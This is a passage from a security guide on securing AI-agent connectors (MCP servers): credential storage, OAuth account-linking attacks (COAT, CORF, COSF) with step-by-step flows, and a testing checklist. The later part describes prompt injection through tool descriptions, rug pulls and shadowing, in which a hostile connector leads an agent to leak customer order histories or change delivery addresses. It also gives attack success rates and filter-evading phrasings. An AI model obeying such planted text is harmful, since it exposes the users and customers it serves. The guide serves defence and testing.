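A key store helps against a hostile connector only if it checks which program is requesting a credential. Each item in the macOS Keychain has a list of programs that may read it without the user's approval. Silverfort's *Skipping the lock*, published in July 2026, found that Claude Code created its item through a general-purpose Apple tool called "security". This put the tool on the item's list, and any program can run the tool. A single command returned the user's Anthropic login and the tokens of all connected MCP servers, with no password prompt.

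Silverfort tested version 2.1.185. An unrelated program, *ai-usagebar 0.6.0*, already relied on the same behaviour for a harmless purpose. Its source code on Docs.rs reads the Keychain item through the same Apple tool to display how much of an AI subscription someone has used.

Anthropic closed Silverfort's report within 19 minutes, on the grounds that programs running as the same user are already fully trusted. According to Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026), the reasoning is that hostile code could wait until the user needs the token, or capture the password typed into the prompt. A patient attacker could do this, but many malicious packages run once and take what they can get immediately, and a password prompt would stop those.

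Anthropic's Claude Desktop already has this protection. It encrypts its tokens and keeps the encryption key in a Keychain item that lists only the signed Claude application as trusted. Anthropic told Silverfort that it was considering tighter access for Claude Code, but it still held that the behaviour was not a vulnerability.

### What each remedy closes

| Remedy | What it closes | What it leaves open |
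|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Direct access to the host's memory | Files and variables available to the same account |
| Separate user account | The employee's private files and processes | Files open to everyone, inherited variables |
| Container | Files and processes outside the container | Shared folders, variables passed in, the network |
| One secret per connector | Variables meant for other connectors | Configuration files and key stores |
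| Operating-system key store | Stray plain-text copies, other accounts | Any program the item trusts |
| Outbound network limits | Sending secrets to unlisted addresses | Sending them through permitted services or the agent |
| Pinned and reviewed package | Unnoticed updates | Malicious code that the reviewer missed or that arrives later |

A separate process is the weakest of these on its own. The documentation of Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, lists it as a form of isolation, but on Linux a program can normally read the initial environment variables of any other program running under the same account. Running the connector under a separate user account fixes this, but hosts usually start local connectors under the employee's account. An administrator therefore has to write a small launch script that switches accounts or run the connector as a separate service.

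Containers are often more practical. A container is a closed-off environment where a program sees only the files and variables it has been given. Winterford and colleagues warn that containers move the storage problem rather than solve it, because anyone who can run Docker's "inspect" command on the machine can read the secrets passed to a container. Another connector could therefore read them if it runs outside the container under an account that is allowed to use Docker. The label package inside the container can't run the command unless the shop gives it control of Docker, and it can't read the host's configuration file unless the shop shares the folder containing that file.

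Some common advice makes it harder to give each connector only its own secret. Netwrix recommends replacing keys in configuration files with references to environment variables. This keeps the keys out of files that a team might share, but it can put them in the host's environment, where other connectors may inherit them. The shop should set each variable only for the connector that needs it.

Oliveira and Fiser could not find a way for Claude Desktop to fetch secrets from a key store itself, so they built a launch script that combines several of these measures. The configuration file contains only placeholders. When the host starts a connector, the script takes the real secret from the key store and passes it to the connector in a fresh container. The connector still receives its own secret and can leak it. Only a credential broker, which adds the secret to the request outside the connector,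 would prevent that.

Network limits work best for connectors with one narrow job. The label package needs to reach only the label vendor's addresses, so the shop can block all others, including the cloud metadata service. The limits help less if the permitted service accepts content from anyone. For example, a hostile GitHub connector could save stolen secrets in the attacker's GitHub repository without contacting an unusual address.

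Pinning means installing one exact version of a package and checking that its contents match a saved fingerprint. Several installation examples in Anthropic's manual use npx without a version number, so npx chooses the version. The shop should also pin its connector's dependencies, since any of them can contain hostile code. It should turn off npm's installation scripts where the connector works without them, because Mitiga's attack began with such a script.

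Pinning a package fixes its version but not the versions of anything it installs later. OSV's *MAL-2026-10473* describes an npm package that regularly asked its operator's server for commands and installed whatever package and version the server named. It also used the user's Claude Code token to look up their name, email address and organisation, which it sent to the operator. A container that could connect only to approved servers would have blocked both the commands and the transfer of the user's details, provided the operator's server was not approved.

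The shop could run a pinned version of the label package in a container that has no shared folders, holds only the label key as a secret, and can connect only to the label vendor. The package could then no longer read the other three credentials. It could do only what the hosted version can, which still includes influencing the other tools.

### A test with a dummy secret

The shop can test its setup with fake secrets and a harmless program in place of the connector. A developer can write this program in about an hour. It tries to read a few places where credentials might be stored and reports only which ones it could open, so that no secret enters the model's context.

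1. Create a different random string for each place to test. Put one in the host's environment under a name such as TEST_TOKEN, and another under a plain name such as TEST_URL. Put a third in the configuration file as the key of an unused connector, and a fourth in a private file in the employee's home folder.
2. Add the stand-in to the host in the ordinary way, with no special protection, and let it look for all four strings. It should find at least the two in files. If it doesn't, the stand-in probably has a fault, and a clean result later would mean nothing.
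3. Start the stand-in again with the account, container and launch script intended for the real connector. Each string it still finds marks an open path.
4. Let the stand-in send one of the strings to a web address that the shop controls but has not put on the permitted list. If the string arrives, the network limit isn't working.
5. Send a request through the real connector with another random string as its bearer token. The service will refuse it. Then search the logs of the host, the connector and any proxy for the string.

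The key store needs a slightly different test, because an item that the tester creates may have different access rules from the host's own item. The shop can sign the host in to an empty test account, then have the stand-in request the item that the host created. On macOS, a password prompt is a good result. If the Keychain returns the item without a prompt, a hostile connector running under the same macOS account as the stand-in could read it. The stand-in should discard the contents, and the shop should revoke the test account's token afterwards.

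The test covers only the places that somebody thought to include. The shop should repeat it after each host update, since an update can change where credentials are stored. Even without an update, Claude Code saves the login in a plain-text file if the Keychain is locked, which can happen when someone logs in to a Mac remotely.

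## Protecting the step in which a user authorises a connection

An attacker can gain access without reading a stored token by interfering while a user sets up the connection. During setup, the user's browser moves between several websites, and the program that collects the token has to keep track of which user started the process and which service the token is for. If the program gets either wrong, it can save an employee's token under an attacker's account.

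### Connectors with their own authorisation servers

Traditionally, a well-known company such as Google runs the authorisation server, which everyone trusts, and outside developers write the programs that ask it for access. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Cross-app Attacks* that these roles are reversed on a platform where anyone can publish a connector. The platform is the OAuth client for all its connectors, and each connector's publisher supplies the authorisation server.

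To add a connector, the publisher enters the address of the connector's login page and the token address, where the platform exchanges authorisation codes for tokens. A hostile publisher can enter the addresses of their own servers. A review before publication does little to prevent this, because the publisher can run a normal login page during the review and change it afterwards. Some platforms also let people share connectors through a private link without review.

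In 2015 and 2016, researchers described attacks by malicious authorisation servers, which they called mix-up attacks. The attacks seemed impractical at the time because few websites would put an unknown company's login button next to Google's. An open marketplace for connectors removes that obstacle.

### Cross-app OAuth account takeover

Suppose the shop has moved its connections to such a platform, and the label vendor has published a hosted connector there. The platform uses one callback address for all connectors. If the vendor is hostile, it can carry out the attack that Luo and colleagues call cross-app OAuth account takeover (COAT).

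1. The vendor starts to connect its own account to the customer-relations system and copies the request that the platform sends there. The request contains the platform's client ID, which is not a secret.
2. An employee of the shop clicks "Connect" on the label connector. The platform creates a random value called the state, records in the employee's browser session that this state belongs to the label connector, and sends the browser to the vendor's login page.
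3. The vendor's server shows no login page. It redirects the browser to the customer-relations system with the copied request, after putting the employee's state into it.
4. To the customer-relations system, this looks like an ordinary request from the platform. The employee approved the platform months ago and still has an open session, so the system issues a code without asking again.
5. The browser takes the code and the state to the platform's callback address. The platform confirms that the state matches the employee's session.
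6. The platform looks up the state, finds the label connector, and sends the code to the vendor's token address.
7. The vendor cannot redeem the code directly, because the customer-relations system also requires the platform's client secret. The vendor therefore starts another connection from its own account on the platform and inserts the stolen code at the callback. The platform redeems it and saves the employee's access under the vendor's account.

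The vendor can now read the shop's complaints and emails through the platform. The vendor never sees the token, so storing it more safely would not have helped.

The state worked as intended in step 5, because the same browser started and finished the flow. But the state only records which connector the platform contacted first, and the platform never compared that connector with the service that issued the code.

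PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), OAuth's code-verifier check, does not stop the attack either. The customer-relations system ties each code to the verifier-derived value in the request, but the vendor controls the request in step 3. The vendor can start its own connection early and put the value from that flow into the employee's request. When the vendor later inserts the stolen code into its own flow, the platform supplies the matching verifier.

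The attack is easiest to miss when the honest service skips its consent page for a client that the user has approved before. Microsoft, GitHub, Dropbox and the electronics maker Xiaomi all support skipping the page. At GitHub, Dropbox and Xiaomi, Luo and colleagues could suppress it by changing a setting in the copied request. If the page does appear, the employee has a chance to notice that a label printer is requesting access to customer complaints.

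### A separate callback address for each connector

Luo and colleagues recommend giving every connector its own callback address containing a unique ID. When a browser arrives at the callback, the platform compares the connector in the address with the one it recorded at the start, and stops if they differ. In the example, the browser would arrive at the customer-relations connector's address while the employee's session still recorded the label connector. The vendor cannot get around this check by writing its own callback address into the request, because a properly configured service refuses any address not on its list.

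Separate addresses do not help if the platform never makes the comparison. Five of the platforms the team tested had separate addresses and were still vulnerable to COAT.

A platform that identifies the connector by the callback address alone is vulnerable to a different attack, which the team calls cross-app OAuth request forgery (CORF). The hostile connector's login page sends the employee's browser to an honest connector's callback address, along with a code for the attacker's own account at that service. The platform then links the employee to the attacker's account, so the attacker can see anything the agent saves there. Comparing the recorded connector with the one in the address prevents this attack too.

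In OAuth's existing defence against mix-up attacks, the authorisation server includes its identifier, called the issuer, in its response, and the client checks that it matches the server it chose. MCP clients make this check when the browser returns with an authorisation code. On connector platforms the check is often inadequate, because two connectors can share an issuer. For example, Dropbox's official connector and an outside developer's Dropbox connector use the same authorisation server.

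Publishers on these platforms also tend to enter server addresses by hand. A hostile publisher could enter an honest service's issuer next to their own token address, so the issuer check would succeed but the code would still go to the publisher. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, allows issuer checks as a substitute only if the platform uses the issuer to look up the server's addresses at run time. The platform must also have dropped the implicit grant, an older form of OAuth that sends tokens through the browser.

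The draft describes another attack that depends on false addresses. Some clients prove their identity with a signed statement instead of a client secret, and many name the server's token address as the statement's intended recipient. A hostile server can list an honest server's token address as its own. When the client authenticates to the hostile server for another purpose, such as cancelling a token, the attacker receives a statement that the honest server would accept. This works only if the client uses the same keys and client ID with both servers. The draft's preferred defence is for clients to name the server's issuer identifier as the recipient instead, but using different keys for each server also prevents the attack.

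### Tests of 18 platforms

Luo and colleagues examined 18 mainstream platforms for workflow automation, voice assistants and smart homes, after excluding six that were closed to outside developers. Eleven were vulnerable to COAT and another five to CORF, including products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Only the automation services Zapier and IFTTT compared the connectors properly. Nine of the 16 vulnerable platforms could be attacked with a single click on a link, even if the attacker had never published the hostile connector.

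Microsoft Power Automate had the most serious flaw, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. One click could give an attacker the victim's Outlook email or the secrets in their Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and keys. An open Microsoft session in the browser was enough, even if the victim had never used Power Automate, because Microsoft's services treated the platform as trusted and did not ask for consent.

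Microsoft replaced its shared callback address with separate ones. This kind of change is slow because every outside service has to add a new address to its list before the platform can retire the old one. In the meantime, Microsoft showed users an extra consent page. Such a page has to appear before the platform sends the authorisation code, and it relies on users to reject a connector that may look ordinary.

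By November 2024, nine of the 16 vulnerable platforms had patched their flaws. Six of the nine made the comparison, and the other three only added a consent page. These results are about two years old, so they justify testing a platform but don't show that it is still vulnerable.

The team also found that none of the four open-source platforms it examined (n8n, Activepieces, Automatisch and Nango) made the comparison at the time. The missing check probably matters less on n8n than on a hosted platform, because a malicious community node already runs with n8n's own privileges.

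The customer-relations system in the example could not have prevented the attack, because only the platform knows which connector it contacted first. The shop cannot add the missing comparison either. It can limit which employees may add connectors, but this does not stop an attack that starts from a link, so the shop has to choose a platform that makes the comparison.

### Token vaults that serve many companies

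A company that builds an agent often leaves OAuth to another company's token vault. Each customer of the vault is a tenant, with its own users and connectors. *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how these vaults track which user, tenant and connector each connection belongs to.

COAT is easier to carry out against a shared vault. The attacker opens an account as a tenant and adds a custom connector with a hostile login page, which requires no marketplace review. If the vault uses one callback address for all tenants, the attacker can receive an authorisation code meant for another company's connector. That company can be exposed even if its own agent allows only a few carefully chosen connectors.

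The team demonstrated this on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, with Dropbox as the honest service. AgentCore's vault used the same callback address for every tenant and connector. When a victim used the attacker's connector, the vault sent the victim's Dropbox authorisation code to the attacker. Amazon fixed the flaw by adding a unique ID to each connector's callback address and requiring the ID to match the connector.

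The team found cross-tenant flaws at eight providers of this kind of vault. Besides COAT, these included client ID confusion, which breaks the separation between tenants. Issuer checks were not a realistic alternative, because few authorisation servers return an issuer and all the vaults the team investigated relied on manually entered server addresses.

### Cross-user OAuth session fixation

An attacker can also take over a connection without publishing a connector. In cross-user OAuth session fixation (COSF), the attacker needs only an ordinary account with the agent service and a victim who opens a link.

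1. The attacker logs in to the agent service and clicks "Connect" for the customer-relations system.
2. The service creates a session for this connection under the attacker's account and produces a login link.
3. The attacker sends the link to the shop's head of support, perhaps in an email about a connection that needs renewing.
4. The head of support opens it and reaches the genuine customer-relations system. If they have approved the agent service before, the system may not ask again.
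5. The browser returns to the callback address with a code. The service redeems it and saves the token under the account that started the connection, which is the attacker's.

The attacker can now ask their own agent to read the shop's complaints. This is roughly the reverse of CORF, where the victim's agent ends up using the attacker's account.

Ideally, the service checks who is logged in when the browser returns, but this information is often unavailable during the callback. If the connection starts in a phone app, the login opens in a separate browser that may have no session with the service. If a token vault handles the callback, it usually runs under a different domain, so it cannot read the cookies of the agent's website. Some developers get around this by putting a session identifier in the link, but then the link works for anyone who opens it.

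PKCE does not prevent this attack, because the attack uses a single flow and so the value in the request, the code and the verifier all match. PKCE proves that the code belongs to that request, but the victim could be finishing a request that somebody else began.

An ordinary state parameter fails for a similar reason. The service may correctly check that the state belongs to the browser's session, but the attacker's link put that session there, and it is tied to the attacker's account. Websites usually prevent session fixation by changing the session identifier at login, but that doesn't work here because the attacker logged in before creating the link.

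Before it redeems the code, the service therefore has to confirm that the user who finished the flow is the one who began it. If the callback has access to the user's login session, the service can compare the two users directly. Otherwise, it can prompt the user to log in again, or redirect the browser to the agent's website or app and make the comparison there. The service must fix the address of that redirect in advance, because an attacker who could change it could send users to a site of their choice.

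Luo and colleagues found 40 vendors vulnerable to COSF, including ordinary apps with connectors, integration platforms and providers of agent infrastructure. This count is a poor guide to how common the flaw is, but their test of a scanning tool gives a better idea. Of 27 Android apps in which they had confirmed account linking, 23 were vulnerable. The tool detected 20 of these and raised no false alarms. The team had searched for apps that link accounts through a cloud service, so the result applies to that design and not to Android apps generally.

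### Amazon's repair and the draft standard

AgentCore was also vulnerable to COSF, and the fix requires work from Amazon's customers. AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding*, part of the AgentCore manual, describes the fix. After the user approves access, AgentCore sends the browser to an address on the customer's own website. Code at that address checks the user's login session to see whether this is the person who started the connection. If so, the code calls AgentCore with the user's identity and the identifier of the connection attempt, and AgentCore fetches the token. If not, the code makes no call and AgentCore does not fetch the token.

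This division of work is sensible because AgentCore has no access to the website's login sessions, but each customer can get the comparison wrong. AWS warns developers to take the user's identity from the active browser session, not from a remote session cache. Otherwise, the application could confirm the attacker's identity while the victim is at the keyboard. In local testing, AWS's starter toolkit makes the confirming call itself, so a successful test there does not show that the finished application checks the user's identity. Each login link expires after ten minutes, which gives an attacker little time to get someone to open it.

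The IETF draft by Würtele and colleagues covers COAT and COSF, and two of its four authors also worked on the papers about these attacks. IETF's *Call for adoption* (2025) asked members of the OAuth working group to say by 17 October whether they supported the draft. The group published its first version that December. Version 03, dated 5 July 2026, will expire on 7 January 2027 unless the group replaces it.

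The draft is meant to supplement the IETF's existing OAuth security advice, and its requirements may still change. A vendor that says it follows the current OAuth security standard may therefore have none of these protections, so the shop should ask about the specific comparisons.

### Flaws in remote MCP servers

Zhou and colleagues found in May 2026 that 40.55% of live remote MCP servers had no authentication. They also tested how well other servers implemented OAuth. To avoid registering by hand with each of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, they kept only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown client register automatically.

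They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that required no authentication, seven that skipped user interaction and 573 that they could not test. This left 119 servers. The untestable group included 316 servers behind strict company access controls, some of which were probably better protected than the 119. The 119 are therefore not a random sample of MCP servers and may make MCP servers look less secure than they are.

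The team's tool raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. Every server had at least one flaw.

| Flaw | Servers (of 119) | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any callback address | 114 | A client of their own that can receive a user's code |
| Server does not insist on proper PKCE | 81 | The ability to redeem an intercepted code |
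| Consent page does not show where the code will go | 72 | A better chance that the user approves a hostile request |
| Server checks the callback address too loosely | 28 | In the worst cases, codes meant for another client |
| Server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 | A familiar name on the consent page |
| Connector omits PKCE when it logs in to the service behind it | 12 | A weaker second login to attack |
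| Connector puts a changeable return address in the state | 7 | A way to redirect the user's code |
| Codes work more than once | 6 | Extra tokens from a stolen code |
| State is missing or predictable | 3 | A way to link a user to the wrong account |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the paper's total. The paper does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusions.

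The researchers found a flaw in every server, which is less surprising given that they selected servers with automatic registration. The most common flaw is a form of automatic registration that accepts any callback address. A server that lets unknown clients register may have trouble distinguishing a new web-based agent from an attacker's website.

An attacker who exploits this flaw still has to persuade a user to open a link, log in and approve access. PKCE does not prevent the attack because the attacker's own client created the code verifier. The last defence is then the user's decision on the consent page, so it is more worrying that 72 servers hid the destination.

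Some of the other flaws do little harm alone. Without PKCE, for example, an attacker can redeem an intercepted code but must first intercept it. One server for documents and projects in the study both lacked PKCE and accepted any callback address. An attacker could alter a genuine login link to send the code to the attacker's site, then use the code to take over the user's account. The study found flaws in at least three of its four categories on 39 servers.

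A server for managing database projects had a flaw in how it logged in to the service behind it. It put the user's final return address in the state parameter without protecting it from changes. An attacker could substitute another address and send the resulting link to a user. After the user logged in, the server forwarded the authorisation code to that address. The server should have kept the return address in its own records and sent only a random state value.

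The researchers confirmed each flaw on the live servers but tried complete takeovers only in controlled environments. They did not give every flaw a severity score. They received nine CVE numbers, which identify publicly recorded flaws, and seven of these concern open registration. There is good evidence that account takeover is possible on some of these servers, but it doesn't show on how many.

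Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers refuse requests without PKCE and restrict the callback addresses they accept. They also recommend replacing automatic registration with a method preferred in the November 2025 MCP specification. In this method, a client identifies itself through a document on a web domain, so an attacker cannot easily claim another company's identity.

### Consent in MCP proxies

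A remote connector that stands in front of another service, sometimes called an MCP proxy, can make that service's consent page ineffective. Würtele and colleagues describe this problem for any program that obtains access on behalf of several clients, as an MCP proxy can.

Suppose the label vendor is honest and its hosted connector logs in to the shop's carrier account. The connector uses the same client ID with the carrier for every agent. An employee approved the connector when the shop set up its agent. An attacker now registers their own client with the connector, using a callback address they control, and sends the employee a login link.

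The connector forwards the employee to the carrier. The carrier recognises the connector's client ID and skips its consent page because the employee has already approved the connector. The connector then sends a code to the attacker's client. The attacker can exchange the code for a token and order labels at the shop's expense, although the employee never approved the attacker's client.

To prevent this, the connector can show its own consent page before it sends the user to the carrier. The page has to name the client requesting access, and the connector must store the user's answer for that client only. The user may then see two consent pages in a row, which is inconvenient but safe.

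Alternatively, each client can have its own registration with the carrier, so the carrier can request consent for each one separately. This requires only one consent page, but someone has to register every client with every service, which is hardly practical for a connector that accepts unknown agents automatically.

### A checklist for testing a platform

Most of these tests require two test accounts on the platform, accounts without real data at two services, and a web debugging proxy, a program that can pause and edit the browser's requests. The tester should get the provider's permission first. Tests 2 to 4 come from a 2025 paper by Luo and colleagues, who have also published COVScan, a tool that helps with these tests.

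1. **Run a normal connection.** Connect both services without changing anything. If this fails, a failure in a later test proves nothing. Start a new flow for every test, because a state should work only once.
2. **Compare the callback addresses.** Start to connect each service and find the callback address in the request to its login page. If the two addresses are the same, the platform is probably open to COAT. Ask the provider whether it checks issuers and uses them to look up the token address.
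3. **Change the connector in the address.** If the addresses differ, start to connect service A and pause when the browser returns to the platform. Replace A's ID in the callback address with B's, but leave the code and state unchanged. If the connection succeeds, the platform is open to COAT.
4. **Change the code as well.** If the platform refused the connection in test 3, repeat the test with an unused code from service B. If the connection succeeds this time, the platform is open to CORF. If it fails again, the platform is probably comparing the connectors.
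5. **Repeat the comparison across tenants.** For a token vault, set up two test tenants and add the same service to each. The callback addresses should differ, and the vault should refuse a flow that starts in one tenant and returns to the other's address.
6. **Finish a connection as someone else.** Start a connection from the first test account and copy the link before opening it. Open the link in another browser where the second account is logged in, and approve access. If the first account receives the connection, the platform is open to COSF. Repeat this in a browser with no login to the platform, and from the phone app if there is one. Where the platform's own link leads to a separate login link at the service, test both.
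7. **Connect a second client to an MCP proxy.** Approve one test client, then connect another with a different name and callback address. A consent page should name the new client before the connector sends it a code. If no such page appears, the connector is reusing the earlier consent.
8. **Test the MCP server's own login.** Try to register a client with an unfamiliar callback address, request a code without PKCE, and redeem one code twice. The server should refuse the last two. If it accepts the registration, its consent page should at least show where the code will go.
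9. **Check the customer's part of the repair.** On AgentCore, or any vault with a similar design, run test 6 against the deployed application as well as the vault's sample code. Read the code that confirms the user and make sure that it takes the identity from the browser's login session.

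## Limiting what a connector can make the agent do

A connector can still send text to the model even with a container and a secure login in place. As in the earlier notes field example, that text can lead the agent to misuse the shop's other connections. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads.

### A leak that passes every check

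Suppose the label tool's description includes a claim that the reference field must contain the customer's email address and past orders because the carrier screens parcels for fraud. An employee asks for a replacement label for order 58213. The model uses its Postgres tool to look up the order and the customer's earlier orders, then copies all of it into the reference field, and the label prints as usual.

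| Check | What it examines | Why the call passes |
|---|---|---|
| Host's tool settings | Whether the agent may use the tool | The shop enabled both tools for support work |
| Input schema | The form of the arguments | A reference field accepts any text |
| Postgres login | The password | The connector uses the real one |
| Postgres permissions | What the service account may read | The account may read orders |
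| Vendor's token check | The token's validity and audience | The token is for this connector |
| Network limits | The destination | The shop has to allow the vendor's address |

Each check confirms only that the agent is allowed to make the call, and none compares the call with the employee's request, so the agent becomes a confused deputy. At 200 labels a day, the vendor could collect up to 200 customers' order histories daily, and the traffic would look like ordinary label printing.

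### Where an attacker can put the instruction

In this example of tool poisoning, the tool's description already contains the instruction when the shop installs the connector. The model reads the description in every session, even if nobody uses the tool.

In a rug pull, the attacker publishes a harmless description and changes it after the shop has approved it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a connector that supports change notifications should send one when its tool list changes, but an attacker can withhold it. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, consider rug pulls particularly effective against connectors launched with npx or its Python counterpart, uvx, because these commands fetch the package again for each run.

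A description can also interfere with another connector's tools, which *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls shadowing. For example, the label connector's description might state that replacements now go through a sorting depot and that the agent must first change the delivery address in Postgres. The parcel then goes to the attacker, even though no customer data leaves the shop. An attacker can also give a tool the same name as a trusted one and claim that the original is out of date.

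The instruction can instead arrive in data the connector returns, such as the text that accompanies a label. The connector's description may be accurate, so checking descriptions doesn't help.

### Attack rates in experiments

In 2025, most attacks of this kind worked. Song and colleagues tried three types of attack on five leading models, with 30 attempts per type, and about 66% succeeded. Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 scenarios on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, and 52.8% of the attacks succeeded. On MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases, more capable models were often easier to exploit, according to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026).

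These rates are now out of date, and models now differ greatly. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*) gave agents harmless tasks, a legitimate connector for files and web requests, a malicious connector, and a folder with a planted secret. They combined 18 models with 45 attacks and 12 setups, made up of eleven agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) and OpenAI's plain programming interface. The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 combinations that produced a result.

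| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

The study counted most of these successes because the model made a call containing the secret or the attacker's address. The secret demonstrably reached the researchers' test server in 255 cases (2.8% of all results). In another 1,067, the model called a tool on the malicious connector that only recorded the call. A real attacker might have received the data in those cases. The true leak rate is probably between 2.8% and 22.9%.

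Success rates varied widely with the wording of the attack. Instructions in Chinese or German that posed as compliance rules succeeded 66% of the time, while the one attack that relied on unusual Unicode characters failed in all 209 attempts. All the attacks were fixed texts based largely on published techniques. Some models may have seen similar texts in training, so the low attack success rates against them may not hold for newly written attacks.

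Later models do better still, at least in their developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of instructions in outside content that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI also retired a test called "Connectors" because recent models had saturated it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on an outside benchmark for resisting such instructions.

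A low rate per attempt can still be too high for a connector that the agent uses all day. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With Astra's remaining 0.21% and 200 label requests, the chance of at least one success would be about 34% if attempts were independent. Real attempts are not. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same verdict, so repeating a failed wording will usually achieve little. An attacker would do better to vary the wording and reuse whatever works.

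In published tests, the success of repeated attacks depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported in February that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The Decoder reported that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against the newer Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

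### Fewer connectors in each session

Maloyan and Namiot also tested sessions with different numbers of servers, one of them hostile. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with only the hostile server, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The rates would probably be much lower with current models, but every extra connector still gives an attacker more tools to misuse.

The shop can leave the data warehouse out of support sessions with almost no loss, because replacing a broken parcel doesn't require sales history. It can also remove tools that a job doesn't need. GitHub's connector has a read-only mode for this purpose, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to the Model Context Protocol project's March post.

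This defence doesn't work when one job needs both the private data and the untrusted connector. Requesting a label from the vendor, for example, requires an address from Postgres. The shop could have a short conventional program, instead of the model, read the address and send it to the vendor, without returning the vendor's text to the model. The agent would lose some flexibility, but printing a label requires very little. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers, describes the same trade-off between flexibility and security for agents in general.

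### Fixed descriptions and distinct tool names

A host can stop rug pulls in descriptions by saving a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and input schema when the shop approves the connector. If the fingerprint changes, the host blocks the tool until someone approves it again. None of the 12 setups in Shaikh and Montaruli's study did this. Some developers have started to do so. *SchemaCaps* (2026), a paper about tool updates that widen an agent's authority, cites a release of Vercel's AI SDK that detects changed tools.

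Re-approval takes time because legitimate connectors change often and the reviewer has to read the full description and schema each time. The reviewer should preferably do this through the account that the agent will use, because MCP allows a server to offer different tools to callers with different permissions. A reviewer who sees frequent harmless updates may also start approving them without reading them.

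A matching fingerprint proves only that the description hasn't changed since approval. If the description already contained a malicious instruction at that point, the host will preserve it. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the results of calls.

The shop can avoid the vendor's wording by writing its own short description of the label tool and giving only that to the model. *Weighing the Envelope* mentions TRUSTDESC, which automates this by generating descriptions from a tool's code. The shop cannot use TRUSTDESC for the hosted connector because its code is on the vendor's computers.

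Blocking duplicate tool names also helps. The framework Pydantic AI does not load two tools with the same name, which stopped 14 of the 45 attacks before they reached the model and lowered the overall success rate to 16.6%. However, this also prevents two legitimate connectors from running together if each has a "search" tool. MCP instead recommends distinguishing such tools, for example by putting a server identifier before the name. The shop should choose that identifier itself, because a connector could copy another connector's name.

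### Filters for suspicious text

Filters need few resources, but attackers can often get around them by choosing different words. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for encoded text, unusually long descriptions, and commands involving tools or web addresses. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks, but also flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions, six of them because they recommended another tool from the same connector. The attacks it missed included instructions phrased as company policy, instructions in other languages, and instructions in returned data.

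In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) found that six models refused crude instructions to leak a secret. When they presented the same leak as something routine, such as a required integrity signature, GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 0% to 100% with the most effective wordings. Filters on outgoing data also missed leaks, including one that converted the agent's output to a standard form before checking it and missed every secret written in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code.

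The false claim about fraud screening would probably pass such filters, because carriers sometimes require extra information. The shop can still use a filter to catch careless attackers, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a connector is safe.

### Human approval of tool calls

Maloyan and Namiot tested two host policies, one that prompts the user before data moves between servers and one that forbids such movement entirely.

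| Rule for data between servers | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbid it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but lowered the task completion rate by seven percentage points. How well it works in an office depends on whether employees read the prompts. Song and colleagues interviewed the 20 participants in their user study and found that people had grown tired of security alerts and paid them less attention. The participants had also struggled to identify the four malicious servers in a set of twelve.

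The host should ask the employee for approval just before it sends the label request, and show every argument in full. If it asks before the Postgres lookup, the employee sees a normal search for a customer who has just complained. The harm becomes visible only in the label request, where the reference field contains the customer's email address and past orders. For this reason, MCP recommends that hosts show users the inputs before sending them to a server.

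Some hosts skip the confirmation prompt for tools marked as read-only. An untrusted connector can mark any of its tools this way, so the MCP rules require hosts not to trust its marks. A correctly marked tool can still be unsafe, because a read-only search on the vendor's server sends the vendor whatever the model puts in the query. Guo and colleagues found that agents often performed file operations without confirmation but usually required it before running code, which made attacks through files more likely to succeed.

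Human approval can also fail when the approver is misled about why an action is needed. The agent framework Agno, for example, can require confirmation before a tool runs, but Shaikh and Montaruli note that this checks the action, not the text that caused it. If the employee believes that the carrier needs the order history, the confirmation prompt does not protect the data.

Asking people to approve every call would quickly wear them down. The shop could send routine labels without a prompt if conventional code has checked the arguments, and ask only about the exceptions. For changes to orders, the employee should see the old and new values side by side, because a new delivery address may look plausible on its own.

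### Rules for data that crosses between connections

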